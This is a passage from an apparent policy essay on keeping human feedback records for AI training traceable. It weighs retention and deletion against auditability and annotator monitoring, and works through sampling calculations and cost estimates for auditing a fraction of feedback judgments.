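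Retention limits have a similar drawback. A developer that deletes records after a year has less to leak, but it will have nothing to show an auditor if people fall ill 14 months after R-117's warning. Keeping everything is also risky, because lawyers can obtain records kept for auditors. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) objected to the newspaper's demand for 20 million private ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI was defending its own interests, but its users also had reason to object.

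Deletion requests are harder still, because a chat may already be in an anonymized dataset by the time its user deletes it, as Tom's Hardware reports. Once the developer has cut the link between the chat and the account, it may be unable to find the copy. The developer therefore needs to keep chats traceable to carry out deletion requests, even though cutting the link was meant to protect the user. If it does delete the record, the auditor loses the evidence, and a model already trained on that record stays the same.

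One compromise is to delete the conversation and comment but keep the record's identifier, date, instruction version and training runs, with a note that the text is gone. An auditor could then count the records with deleted text and see which models were trained on them, but couldn't check whether the annotators had judged the answers in those conversations correctly.

### Do monitored annotators play safe?

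The systems that make feedback traceable can also help a company supervise its workers. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor's contractors must install time-tracking software. The company says the software ensures that contractors work the hours they bill and don't use AI to critique AI, as some have done.

Annotators who know that their work will be checked might write safer, more uniform comments. The HelpSteer2 team removed annotations from people who often disagreed with others, and an annotator who expects such a filter has a reason to withhold an unusual objection. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this happens in AI feedback. Accountability may also improve the work, since workers in McDonnell and colleagues' study became more accurate when they had to leave evidence that others could check.

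A developer could test whether keeping annotator codes affects feedback by keeping the codes for a random half of its annotators, discarding them for the rest, and telling each group which applied to them. If the developer planted faults in the answers, it could compare how many faults each group reported and how similar each group's comments were.

### Full records for only some judgments

Developers may reply that partial measures would give them most of the benefit for much less money. For some purposes they are right. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 feedback records contain a fault, such as approval of a dangerous storage time. An auditor who checks $n$ records at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one fault if

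$$1-(1-0.02)^n \ge 0.95, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98}\approx 148.3$$

The auditor therefore needs to check 149 records. This would cost about $8,300, compared with $555,000 for all 10,000, assuming *ProMedical*'s 30 minutes per judgment and Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every fault. An auditor who notices only 70% of them would need 213 records. Rarer faults require much larger samples. If only one record in 500 is faulty, even a perfect auditor would need 1,497 records.

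Finding a fault is easier than measuring how common faults are. At a fault rate of 2%, a sample of 149 would contain about three faults on average, but finding three faults is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 6%. An auditor who finds none can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 2%.

A sample is little help in tracing a particular incident. If the developer keeps full records for only 149 of 10,000 judgments, there is a 1.5% chance that R-117's is among them. This is a good reason to link every record and spend less on the expensive parts, such as written reasons and expert checks.

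Another option is to keep fuller records for disputed judgments. These are likely to include cases where the instructions were unclear or the annotators had real differences of opinion, but they will miss errors that all the annotators share. The developer also can't tell which judgments are disputed until the annotators have made them, and people asked to explain an old choice may invent a reason, as participants in the choice-blindness experiments did.

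*Metric Match* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking an LLM judge by choosing a subset of outputs for people to annotate. It notes that expert oncologists can cost up to $500 an hour. A well-chosen subset may be more efficient than a random one, but the 149-record calculation does not apply if the auditor picks the records that look most useful.

A developer could combine these measures by linking all the records and asking for written reasons on a random 5% of judgments and on every disputed one. If 24% are disputed, as in HelpSteer2, about 28% of the records would include a reason. The comparisons would take 320 hours at *JudgmentBench*'s median time and cost about $35,500 at $111 an hour. If a reason takes only 21 seconds, asking for one every time would add about $6,500, and the selective plan would save $4,700 of that. Many developers might then prefer to collect a reason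 for every judgment. If giving a reason doubles the time, as marking phrases did in the 2007 study, the selective plan would save about $25,600, which makes the case for it much stronger.
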